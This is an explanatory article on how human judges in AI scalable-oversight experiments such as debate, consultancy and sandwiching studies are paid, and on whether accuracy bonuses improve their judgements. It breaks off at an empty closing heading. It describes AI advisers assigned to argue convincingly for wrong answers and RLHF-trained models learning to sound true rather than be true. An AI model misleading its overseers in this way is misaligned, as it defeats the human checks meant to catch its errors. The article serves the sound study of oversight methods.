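# Payment schemes and accuracy incentives for human judges of AI outputs

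## What does a human judge do in an AI oversight study, and why does pay matter?

A payment scheme for human judges sets what they earn for deciding whether an AI's answer is right. Researchers recruit such judges for experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who check them. This problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. If those people cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to give answers that sound true, whether or not they are.

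Oversight experiments test procedures meant to help people judge AI outputs more accurately. The results depend partly on how hard the judges try, since a judge with no reason to read carefully may accept a falsehood that a more careful reader would have caught. This is why researchers are interested in pay and in whether better incentives make judges harder to mislead.

### The basic experiment

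The experiment needs a gap in knowledge that the researcher controls. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, created one with science-fiction stories. Each judge saw a hard reading-comprehension question and two possible answers, but never the story, which averaged about 28,000 characters. The experts had the full story and could show the judge short quotations from it, which the interface marked as genuine. General knowledge helped very little because the plots were invented. In 91% of the debates, the judge's initial confidence in each answer was between 45% and 55%.

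The researchers could pay judges for accuracy only because they knew the correct answers. Someone overseeing a real AI system on an unsettled question has no known answer on which to base payment.

Most of these experiments use debate, consultancy, or both. In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Researchers hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would give the honest side an advantage. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Researchers usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy a deliberately pessimistic model of RLHF, because the judge hears from one unreliable expert and nobody contradicts it.

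A judge's accuracy in one set-up means little by itself because it depends on how hard the questions are, so researchers compare accuracy across set-ups. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) frames the comparison in terms of training, as a question of which procedure helps a weaker judge produce better reward labels for a stronger model's answers.

So far, judges have tended to be more accurate with debate than with consultancy, though there are exceptions. Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time after debates between human experts and 74% after consultancies with a human expert. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the expert, debate had no advantage (78%, against 80% for consultancy), partly because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for falsehoods. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19.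 Among judges who began with mainstream scientific views, debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the newest comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked judges for an answer before and after the arguments, to separate the arguments' effect from what the judges already believed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and stayed near 50% with consultancy.

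These effects are mostly somewhere between seven and sixteen percentage points. Careless judging can hide a difference of that size, or create one.

### What money can change, and what it cannot

The most obvious way for pay to affect a judge's accuracy is through effort. A judge who tries harder can read the whole transcript instead of skimming it, look up a fact, or go back to a quotation that seemed odd. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a study of incentives in decisions made with AI advice, describes the usual assumption that money can raise effort and effort can raise performance. Pay can fail to improve performance if it doesn't raise effort or if the extra effort doesn't help.

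There is some evidence that judges' effort affects their accuracy in debates. Michael and colleagues labelled the causes of error in the human debates where the judge chose wrongly. In 38% of them, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25%, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. The judges earned an hourly wage whatever their score, and the researchers suggested that a bigger incentive for correctness might prevent such early stopping. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which changing the judge's pay would not fix. These percentages are based on only about two dozen mistaken verdicts.

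Pay can also affect whether judges honestly report what they believe. Many studies ask judges to state their confidence in each verdict, then check their calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of verdicts that are correct. When a well-calibrated judge states 80% confidence, the verdict is correct about 80% of the time. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, verdicts given at 95% confidence or more were correct 88% of the time. Such judges may sincerely overrate their grasp of the case, and paying them to report their confidence honestly only removes reasons to misstate it.

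Honest reporting includes admitting ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films and let them decline any question. Some participants could consult an AI whose answers were usually wrong. In one experiment, people without the AI declined 44% of the questions, and people with it declined 3%. A later experiment paid ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. Among people with AI access, this raised the share of declined questions from 2% to 8%. Many participants probably thought they knew the answers and weren't bluffing, since AI access roughly doubled confidence where the researchers measured it.

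Pay can also affect who takes part. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies in which paid online workers made decisions with AI help. In *Incentive-Tuning*, they warn that low pay for a demanding task, or heavy penalties for errors, can put people off. For the first study in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, and later worried that some of these people had not been very committed. For the second, they hired freelancers who had done well on a trial task and paid them much more for work spread over several weeks. At least one freelancer still passed the job on to somebody else, which the rules allowed.

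A pay scheme that attracts better judges can raise accuracy without making anyone work harder. So to measure how a bonus affects effort, a researcher has to recruit the judges first and then randomly assign them to pay schemes.

Ability, a separate factor, is what judges can do when they are trying, and higher pay cannot raise it within a session. The two best judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged together, on the same hourly wage as everyone else. Practice can raise ability over a longer period. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), online raters checked the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences. Raters without AI help averaged 75.1% in the first wave and 82.7% in a later wave from the same pool. The researchers attribute the improvement to experience with the task,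 though weaker raters may also have dropped out between waves.

### How weak effort can mislead a study in both directions

A hypothetical study compares debate with consultancy and collects 100 verdicts on each. Judges who read carefully would be right 90% of the time after a debate and 70% after a consultancy. But six in ten judges skim the transcript and click at random, so they are right half the time. The debate group then scores 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%, and the consultancy group scores 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50% = 58%.

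The measured gap is 8 points, which is the true gap of 20 multiplied by the share of careful judges. With 100 verdicts per group, a 20-point gap would be clearly distinguishable from chance, but an 8-point gap would not, so the team might well conclude that debate is useless.

Researchers use filters to remove judges who don't read the material. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, dropped 31 of 400 judges for failing questions about the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute. Recchia and colleagues replaced participants who averaged less than two minutes per question. Such filters are less effective at removing people who read at a normal speed but don't think about what they read.

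A different kind of laziness produces the opposite error. Suppose the same team lets the AI argue for whichever answer it prefers, an arrangement called open consultancy, and the AI is right on 80 questions out of 100. The team adds a written explanation to each answer. Judges notice that the AI is usually right, ignore the explanations and accept every answer, so they score 80%. People working without the AI score 65%. The explanations appear to add 15 points, but the judges have not caught any of the 20 errors.

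A third group checks the answers. It accepts 68 of the 80 right ones and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, for an overall accuracy of 78%. This is the only group doing any oversight, but it scores slightly lower than the group that does nothing.

Accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong is called overreliance, and an overall score can conceal it completely. The remedy is to report accuracy separately for the cases where the AI was right and the cases where it was wrong, and to ask whether a method beats plain deference. (Ordinary consultancy has a built-in safeguard, since always agreeing with an adviser who is wrong half the time earns only 50%.)

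Recchia and colleagues found something close to the invented case in their first study. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, and judges who talked to it were right on 71%, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Judges who had first read arguments for both sides were no more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions where the AI was wrong. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and found a downside to presenting both sides. Adding an opponent made judges follow the AI's preferred answer less often, and they did slightly worse when that answer was correct.

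Deference may also account for some of the field's early optimism. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On the factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Part of the gain could come from participants answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the chatbot when they didn't, which works only while people know things that the AI does not.

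### The main ways to pay

Under flat pay, the judge receives a fixed sum or an hourly wage that does not depend on the answers. An accuracy bonus is extra money that depends on how many verdicts are correct. The simplest kind pays a small amount for each correct verdict. Another kind, the threshold bonus, pays the full amount if the judge reaches a set share of correct verdicts and nothing otherwise. For example, Jain and colleagues offered some raters an extra hour's pay for 80% accuracy. Tournament pay gives a bonus only to the judges who rank highest. The sums below are invented examples for a judge who answers ten questions.

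| Scheme | Rule | Pay for 7 right | Pay for 8 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | $5 for the session | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Accuracy bonus per verdict | $5, plus 20 cents for each correct verdict | $6.40 | $6.60 |
| Threshold bonus | $5, plus $2 for at least 8 correct | $5.00 | $7.00 |
| Tournament pay | $5, plus $20 for the best of 40 judges | $25 if best, otherwise $5 | $25 if best, otherwise $5 |

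The difference between the last two columns is the marginal incentive, the extra money a judge can expect from being more accurate by a given amount. Flat pay offers none. The threshold bonus offers a lot for reaching the threshold, but nothing for improving from five right to six or from eight to nine. In a tournament, the marginal incentive depends on the rivals, and a judge who expects to finish in the middle has little to gain from being more accurate.

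All of these appear in the studies that Kaur and colleagues reviewed, and some studies also deduct money for wrong answers. Of the 97 papers, 83 mentioned base pay and 52 mentioned a bonus, but only 12 discussed how the incentives might have affected the results.

### A few cents against a real decision

Bonuses in these experiments tend to be small. Liu and colleagues paid judges a base rate of $18 an hour, plus 50 cents for naming the right culprit in a detective story. If rereading the debate raises a judge's chance of being right from 60% to 80%, the judge earns an extra ten cents on average, which is what the base rate pays for 20 seconds.

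Someone who decides whether a company can trust a new AI system risks their job and reputation, and a mistake may harm other people. Kaur and colleagues note that money, rather than the imagined stakes of the decision, can become the main motive for participants recruited online. Jain and colleagues tried to give their raters another motive by explaining why checking AI output matters.

Real overseers differ from study participants in more than the size of the reward. Real stakes can make judgements less accurate. Recchia and colleagues point out that an evaluator may lean towards believing a model because the institution stands to gain from a favourable verdict, or because a model worth paying someone to evaluate is presumably competent. A study that pays a bonus per correct verdict also makes participants lose the same amount for trusting a bad answer as for rejecting a good one, whereas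 approving a dangerous system could do far more harm than holding back a safe one.

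## How have oversight experiments paid their judges?

Two experiments from 2022 paid their judges for correct answers and found that debate did not help them. A year later, Michael and colleagues paid their judges an hourly wage and found that debate helped. The experiments also differed in who the judges were, what they could read and how long the debates lasted, so the results don't show that bonuses make debate less helpful.

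### One round of arguments

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired freelance writers to argue about stories of roughly 5,000 words. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Each had 500 characters and could add as many as three quotations from the story. A judge then had 90 seconds to choose an answer, and could open the whole story but didn't have time to read it all.

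The researchers compared three versions of the task, in which judges saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with the quotations and the arguments. The 194 judges did the task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had all scored above 90% on a reading test.

Judges earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents if they were right. The researchers set a low base and a generous bonus to discourage guessing. They estimated that a judge who took 90 seconds per question and was right 65% of the time would earn $16.40 an hour. Judges could not abstain, and running out of time counted as a wrong answer.

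The bonus made up most of a typical judge's earnings, but greater accuracy raised those earnings only modestly. At 40 questions an hour, a judge who flipped a coin would earn $14 an hour, and being right ten percentage points more often would add $1.60. Because judges were paid by the question, they also had a reason to hurry. A judge who guessed after 30 seconds on each question could have made $42 an hour for as long as the work lasted.

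The researchers stopped this with a separate check. About one question in ten was a gold question that any honest reader could answer, and they barred judges who had answered at least five of these and got fewer than 60% right. Only 6.2% of judges were barred. The median score on the gold questions was 88.9%, so most judges were at least somewhat attentive.

The quotations made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not. On one group of questions, about half of the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments.

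### Two rounds, and money for abstaining

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments because one round might be too short for anyone to expose a lie. They also chose judges more carefully, hiring 32 freelancers for a pilot and keeping the better 16. The judges gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the replies, with up to five minutes for each. For comparison, they also judged questions with only the story and quotations.

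Judges answered on a seven-point slider. The middle position meant abstaining, and the three positions on each side meant increasing confidence in the answer on that side. The bonus depended on the position chosen and which answer was correct, and the researchers changed the amounts partway through. The paper does not report the judges' base pay.

| Response | Bonus under the first rule | Bonus under the second rule |
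|---|---|---|
| Right, fully confident | 60 cents | 45 cents |
| Right, moderately confident | 45 cents | 40 cents |
| Right, slightly confident | 30 cents | 35 cents |
| Abstained | 15 cents | 20 cents |
| Wrong, slightly confident | −5 cents | −17 cents |
| Wrong, moderately confident | −30 cents | −33 cents |
| Wrong, fully confident | −60 cents | −55 cents |

Suppose a judge thinks an answer has probability *p* of being right. Under the first rule, choosing it with slight confidence earns 30*p* − 5(1 − *p*) cents on average, which is more than the 15 cents for abstaining once *p* is above 57%. Full confidence becomes the best choice above 67%. Under the second rule, the thresholds are about 71% and 81%. The researchers modelled expected pay in steps of five percentage points and describe the thresholds as 60% and 70% for the first rule, and 75% and 85% for the second.

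The first rule paid for confidence, but it gave judges no reason to distinguish moderate confidence from near certainty. A judge who was 70% sure and one who was 99% sure would both have maximized their expected pay by pushing the slider all the way.

The researchers changed the rule because judges were more confident than expected. In a survey after the pilot, several judges said they avoided abstaining because they didn't like to look indecisive or thought the job was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. Besides changing the amounts, the researchers reminded judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong and reassured them that frequent abstentions would not disqualify them.

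Abstentions then rose from 7.1% to 22.0% for verdicts given after both rounds of argument, while wrong answers fell from 20.7% to 13.3% and right answers from 72.2% to 64.7%. Among judges who saw only quotations, abstentions rose from 7.7% to 19.6%. When the researchers excluded abstentions, they found no significant effect of the arguments, the replies or the pay rule on accuracy.

Under the first rule, judges did slightly worse with arguments than without them, and under the second this gap disappeared. Parrish and colleagues suggest that arguments may be more harmful when little is at stake. I would not rely on this suggestion, because the original gap was not statistically significant, and the judges received a reminder along with the second rule and had had more practice by then.

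It is also debatable whether the second rule raised the stakes. The difference between a fully confident right answer and a fully confident wrong one shrank from $1.20 to $1.00. The second rule rewarded caution more, but judges had less to gain from effort. A judge who has no idea, but could become 90% sure by reading more closely, would raise their expected bonus from 15 to 48 cents under the first rule but only from 20 to 35 cents under the second.

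### Could weak incentives explain the null results?

Judges in the one-round study seem to have hurried. The median judge took 54 seconds with the quotations alone and 57 seconds with the quotations and arguments. Two full-length arguments total about 1,000 characters and take most people around 40 seconds to read, so many judges must have skimmed them, skipped them, or read them instead of searching the story. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them misleading.

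It isn't clear that more effort would have made the judges more accurate. Judges who said they read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they ignored them. Judges who spent longer on each question were no more accurate either, though this is weaker evidence, since a slow reader isn't necessarily a careful one. In the pilot, doubling the time limit from 60 to 120 seconds made almost no difference.

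Judges on the same pay terms did better when they had quotations, which is the best evidence against blaming the pay for the arguments' failure to help. The judges were trying hard enough for useful help to show up in the results. In the two-round study, hand-picked judges with more time and larger possible bonuses still gained nothing from the arguments.

Weak incentives may have made the results less clear, then, but they are unlikely to be the main reason that debate failed. Michael and colleagues give three reasons why their result was different. Their debates could continue until the judge was satisfied, which put pressure on debaters not to lie. Judges could also ask questions, and they had to rely on the debaters, whereas the earlier judges could open the story and learn a good deal by skimming. Michael and colleagues don't list pay as a reason, but it could still have mattered, because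 neither of the earlier studies had a flat-pay group for comparison.

The writers had money at stake too. In the one-round study, a writer earned money for each pilot judge who chose the answer the writer had argued for: 10 cents if the answer was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong. The two-round study paid 20 and 75 cents. The researchers paid more for deception because it is harder. Such a scheme tests judges against motivated opponents, so a null result depends on the writers' incentives as well as the judges'.

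### Flat pay and a large improvement

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) paid no bonus and found a large benefit from AI help, which came through a chat rather than a debate. Participants chatted with an AI assistant that often made mistakes, then answered a multiple-choice question themselves. Researchers call this design sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between the participants' and experts'.

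Five people answered exam questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic and professional subjects. Another five answered questions about long stories, with five minutes for each. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

A data-labelling company, Surge AI, paid the judges at least $20 an hour. They got nothing extra for correct answers, but the researchers thought all of them made a serious effort, and each sent several pages of questions and comments. The instructions also gave the judges a target, stating that the assistant alone would get less than three quarters of the answers right and that the researchers wanted to know whether people could reach 80 or 90%.

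Participants had to answer before the timer ran out, even if they were guessing, and state their confidence on a five-point scale. The lowest point was 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four answers. The instructions said that a confident wrong answer was much worse than an uncertain one, but this distinction did not affect their pay.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
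| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Average confidence, alone | 54% | 38% |
| Average confidence, with the assistant | 80% | 75% |

On the exam questions, the assistant raised confidence by 26 points but accuracy by only 18. When the participants' combined vote was at maximum confidence, it was right 81% of the time. Paying participants to report their confidence honestly might have reduced this overconfidence, but the researchers suggested calibration training instead.

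These figures come from four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who scored far higher than the others without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). They could not fully rule out cheating, but their other dealings with these two people suggested that they were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading.

The order of the work matters more for the question of pay. Everyone used the assistant first, so the researchers point out that any learning would have raised the unassisted scores and made the assistant look less useful. Boredom would have the opposite effect, because someone paid by the hour who tires halfway through will do worse on the second hundred questions, and part of that decline will look like a benefit of the assistant. Nothing in the study shows that this happened, and boredom could hardly explain a gap of 28 points on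 the stories, but an accuracy bonus or a random order would have reduced the concern.

A bonus would not have made the questions easy either. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with only 45 seconds with the text could not reliably answer the same kind of story questions, even when they had strong incentives to be right.

### The terms side by side

Later experiments have mostly used debate or consultancy with AI advisers, and their pay terms vary just as much. "Not reported" means the information is not in the paper.

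| Experiment | Base pay | Bonus for accuracy | Was stated confidence paid for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round (2022) | 15 cents per question | 40 cents per correct verdict | Judges did not state it |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds (2022) | Not reported | Between −60 and +60 cents per response, later −55 to +45 | Yes, through the slider |
| Bowman and colleagues (2022) | At least $20 an hour | None | No |
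| Michael and colleagues (2023) | Hourly wage | None | No, but it counted towards a leaderboard |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) | Not reported for judging; about $16 an hour for the screening survey | Not reported | Not reported |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | $4.50 for about 15 minutes | 50 cents for the right culprit | No |

Only the two-round study clearly tied judges' pay to their confidence. Michael and colleagues scored their judges with a proper scoring rule and asked them to maximise their average score, but the reward was a place on the leaderboard. Liu and colleagues collected confidence ratings and optional written reasons but did not pay for either.

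The bonuses also make up very different shares of judges' earnings. In the one-round study, a judge who was right 65% of the time got 63% of their earnings from the bonus. For the judges of the detective stories, the bonus share was at most 10%.

Judges can have money at stake even without a bonus, if doing well brings more work. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, trained 30 people to judge debates between AI models and kept 21 after a test phase. They selected on how far the judges agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts, rather than on accuracy, because a real overseer would not have the correct answers. Judges who know about such a filter have a reason to write good explanations, and perhaps also to guess what the others will say.

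In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. Whether or not the judges expected this selection, it could explain some of debate's advantage over consultancy in that study, although the two sets of sessions began with similar accuracy, at 63.2% for debate and 61.4% for consultancy.

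### What a review of 97 papers found

Studies in the wider field of human decisions made with AI help often report pay incompletely. Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 papers, of which 88 described some part of the pay. Of those 88, 47 described both base pay and a bonus, and 5 mentioned only a bonus. The review says 41 mentioned only base pay, but its other totals imply 36. Another 8 papers did not mention incentives.

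Researchers mostly chose the amounts by rule of thumb. A few referred to a minimum wage or a website's recommended rate, but researchers rarely explained how they chose a bonus. Some papers gave a fixed sum but not how long the task took, so a reader cannot work out the hourly rate. Others gave a rate without the total.

The bonus formulas also varied. One study paid $5 to anyone with more than 65% accuracy. Another picked one prediction at random and paid $1 if it was right. A third added 5 cents for a correct decision and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. In 36 of the papers, the researchers gave a reason for using incentives, usually to make the experiment more like a real decision. The review found little evidence on whether this works.

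Only 5 papers discussed how the researchers explained the payment scheme to participants. This is a serious gap, because a bonus can influence people only through what they believe about it. In one study, researchers told participants that at least the top half would earn $2 for thoroughness, then paid it to everyone. A table of actual payments would make this look like flat pay, although participants had reason to think they were competing.

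Kaur and colleagues propose five steps for designing a scheme:

1. Decide what the incentives are for, including which behaviour they should encourage.
2. Set a fair base pay, using the difficulty of the task, minimum wages, earlier studies and a pilot.
3. Design the bonus, if there is one. This means choosing the total amount, the type of bonus, the measure of performance and the formula that turns performance into money.
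4. Ask participants whether the pay seemed fair and whether it motivated them.
5. Consider how the scheme may have affected the results, and report it.

They also provide a template for the methods section and a public collection of past schemes. The advice is sensible but untested. The researchers applied it hypothetically to two published studies and did not rerun either one.

A trip-planning study paid 20 pence per correct response. The reviewers considered a larger reward for being right when the AI was wrong, but decided against it because the study was meant to measure how much people naturally rely on AI, and paying them to resist it would change that reliance. An oversight researcher who wants to know how well judges can do under good conditions might reasonably choose the larger reward.

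The review contains little about recent debate experiments because its literature search ended in November 2023. It also does not cover studies that relied only on staff or students.

### Why the accuracy figures cannot be compared

The experiments' results are hard to compare by pay because even their baselines differ. The two 2022 studies that paid bonuses compared debate with reading quotations, while the later study that paid an hourly wage compared debate with a single adviser.

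The experiments also differ in who the judges were. Michael and colleagues had 19 participants, all employed by New York University. Twelve were undergraduates on its debate team and six were members of the research team. People like these may care about judging well whatever they earn, so a bonus that had no effect on them might still affect a stranger doing many small online tasks.

Pay usually varied between studies rather than within them, so their accuracy figures cannot show how pay affected accuracy. The two-round study did change its payment rule, but it also introduced new instructions and did not assign judges at random. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues is an exception because it offered a bonus to only some of the raters doing the same task.

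## Does paying for correct answers make people more accurate?

Paying for correct answers makes people more accurate at some tasks and has little or no effect at others. The best evidence comes from tasks that don't involve AI, such as proofreading, memory tests and logic puzzles, because researchers have often compared different levels of pay for the same task.

### Tasks where effort helps

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people could earn by performing well. The most common result was no change in average performance. Higher pay often made the results less scattered, probably because fewer people gave thoughtless answers.

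That summary may understate how useful pay is for judges. Most of the null results come from bargaining games, markets and choices between gambles, where extra effort may not improve results much. For judgement and decision tasks, the review's table lists 15 results where pay helped, 5 where it made no difference and 8 where it hurt. These counts are only a rough guide, since many of the studies were ones that Camerer and Hogarth already knew about.

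The effect of paying for correct answers can depend on the task. In one experiment, participants studied a list of 28 safeguards that an accountant might look for in an audit. Some received a flat $2, while others earned 10 cents for each item they remembered, plus $5 if they finished in the top five. The second group worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 items on average, compared with 9.8 for the flat-pay group. The difference was smaller when participants only had to recognise the items on a new list, at 16.3 compared with 15.8. Spending longer searching memory can help people recall more items, but it doesn't help much with recognising items they are shown.

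A task is effort-responsive if people can do it better by trying harder. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) tested whether effort-responsiveness explains when bonuses work. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk 50 cents to do one of four tasks, and offered some of them another dollar for reaching a set standard.

| Task | Effect of the $1 bonus | Did workers who took longer do better? |
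|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 spelling mistakes in an article | 1.3 more mistakes found | Yes, by 0.42 mistakes per minute |
| Deciding whether 20 pairs of pictures were identical | More correct answers | Yes, by 0.17 answers per minute |
| Copying out handwriting | No significant effect | No |
| Writing down speech in heavy accents | No significant effect | No |

The picture task is the most similar of the four to judging an AI's answers, because workers had to judge each pair. Workers who could earn the bonus did better even than those who received the full $1.50 regardless of their answers.

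Bonuses didn't improve accuracy in the other two tasks, for different reasons. Workers copied 95.2% of the handwriting correctly without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75.4% of the words right in the accented speech, but listening harder apparently didn't help them make out the rest.

Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot on flat pay before offering a bonus, to see whether people who take longer do better. The test is imperfect because conscientious people may both work slowly and be more accurate, while a slow worker may just be distracted. Still, it suggests that a bigger bonus might have done little to improve accuracy in the one-round debates run by Parrish and colleagues, where slower judges were no more accurate.

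### How large does a bonus have to be?

A bonus can be too small to matter. When Ho and colleagues varied the bonus for proofreading, five cents had no visible effect. Across all the amounts they tried, people found about 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar offered.

This may explain why most of the 14 ways of motivating Mechanical Turk workers that Shaw, Horton and Chen compared in 2011 made little difference. Their bonuses for good work were only 3 cents on top of a base of 30 cents. According to a summary quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the control group averaged 2.08 correct answers, and the two best schemes added almost half an answer. Both tied a worker's pay to what other workers said, and they may have helped by making people think about how others would answer, not only through the money.

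The bonus in Liu and colleagues' detective-story experiment was similarly small relative to the base pay, while the successful bonus in Ho's experiments could triple a worker's pay.

Small payments might even make people less accurate. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* that people who could earn a tiny bonus did worse than people who could earn none. They gave 160 students in Haifa 50 questions from a university entrance test. Everyone received 60 shekels for coming, and three of the four groups also earned money for each correct answer.

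| Pay per correct answer | Average number correct | People with fewer than 16 correct | Average for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 | 6 of 40 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 shekels (about 3 US cents) | 23.1 | 11 of 40 | 30.7 |
| 1 shekel (about 29 cents) | 34.7 | None | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels (about 86 cents) | 34.1 | None | 34.1 |

Much of the difference came from people who barely tried. Eight students in the 0.1-shekel group got nothing right, compared with four in the unpaid group. Gneezy and Rustichini think that mentioning money changes how people see the task. People who aren't offered money may do their best because somebody asked them to, but those who are offered it consider whether the amount is worth the effort.

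The evidence for the dip is fairly weak. If the tiny bonus had no effect, a difference at least this large between those two groups would appear about 9% of the time. The difference between tiny and larger bonuses on the test is much clearer. The researchers also found a similar dip among teenagers collecting for charity, who raised 239 shekels per pair without a commission, 154 with a 1% commission and 219 with 10%.

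People do not seem to expect such a dip. The researchers asked 53 other students to choose a payment scheme for a test-taker whose correct answers would earn the students money. All but seven gave up some of that money to offer the test-taker the 0.1 shekels.

### Why bigger bonuses soon stop helping

In the Haifa experiment, tripling the reward from one shekel to three made no difference to accuracy. Camerer and Hogarth likewise found in their review that introducing a reward for performance was more likely to help than increasing an existing one.

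Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, offered workers a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for meeting a target. The target was either to click a button more than 400 times in three minutes or to find all five differences between two pictures. Workers offered 32 cents did no better than those offered 4. The base payment was one cent per task, so even the smallest bonus was four times as much. The researchers had no group without a bonus, so they couldn't tell whether 4 cents was better than no bonus.

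UCLA Anderson Review's *Trying Out Bonus-Pay Theory on Unsupervised, Low-Skill Tasks* describes an experiment by Kaynar and Siddiq in which 500 workers looked for ten typing errors in a newspaper extract. Workers earned a base payment for finding at least a quarter of the errors and a bonus for finding at least three quarters. When the base was low, raising the bonus from 10 cents to $1 increased the share of workers who earned it from 21% to 36%. When the base was $1, a larger bonus raised the share only from 34% to 37%. The higher base may already have made workers look more carefully, since they had to find some errors to earn it.

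Even pay that looks flat can motivate people who are afraid of losing it. Clients on Mechanical Turk can reject poor work, which costs the worker the payment and lowers their approval rating. Ho and colleagues promised some proofreaders that finding a single mistake would guarantee their pay, and these workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes than others who were offered the same money without the guarantee. An unconditional extra dollar raised the number found by 1.3, as much as a dollar that workers had to earn, perhaps because workers tried harder when they had more to lose. The conditional bonus was cheaper, with total pay averaging 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50.

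Higher pay doesn't always make people more accurate. Mason and Watts found in 2009 that Mechanical Turk workers who were paid more did more tasks but did not do them better. These workers also thought their work was worth more, which may be why the extra money did not motivate them to do better work.

An oversight study that compares a bonus with flat pay will understate how much incentives can improve accuracy if the flat-pay judges think the researchers might reject careless work, because those judges already have a reason to be accurate.

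### Problems that a month's income did not solve

Small bonuses may fail only because they are small. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student answered two questions without a bonus, then two questions of a different type with a possible bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than a typical participant's monthly income.

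The questions are known for producing particular mistakes. In one, 1% of the women at a cancer screening have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it will test positive, so a woman with a positive result has roughly an 8% chance of having cancer. People usually give a much higher figure because they neglect how rare the disease is.

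Students who could win $130 spent 39% longer on their questions than those who could win $1.30. They did significantly better on only one type of question, a pair of trick questions on which accuracy rose from about 38% to 48%. In one of these, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.

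A larger bonus helped on the bat-and-ball question because a little checking exposes the mistake. If the ball costs 10, the bat costs 110 and the total is 120 instead of 110. In the cancer question, people need to know how to combine the three percentages, and without that knowledge they can study a wrong answer for a long time and not see the error.

The null results are stronger for some questions than for others. Enke and colleagues could rule out improvements of more than 3 or 4 percentage points on the more abstract versions of the cancer question and of a logic puzzle about cards, but they could not rule out gains of 14 to 18 points on versions presented in a more familiar way.

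Overconfidence may also have limited the effect. The students were fairly sure of their answers at every level of pay, and someone who already feels certain has little reason to keep thinking. A judge who has accepted a convincing falsehood may be in the same position.

Researchers tend to expect payment to have a larger effect than this. Enke and colleagues asked 68 economists and students familiar with the field to predict the results. On average, they expected the ordinary bonus to improve performance by about 25% and the large one to improve it by another 25%.

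### When trying harder makes people worse

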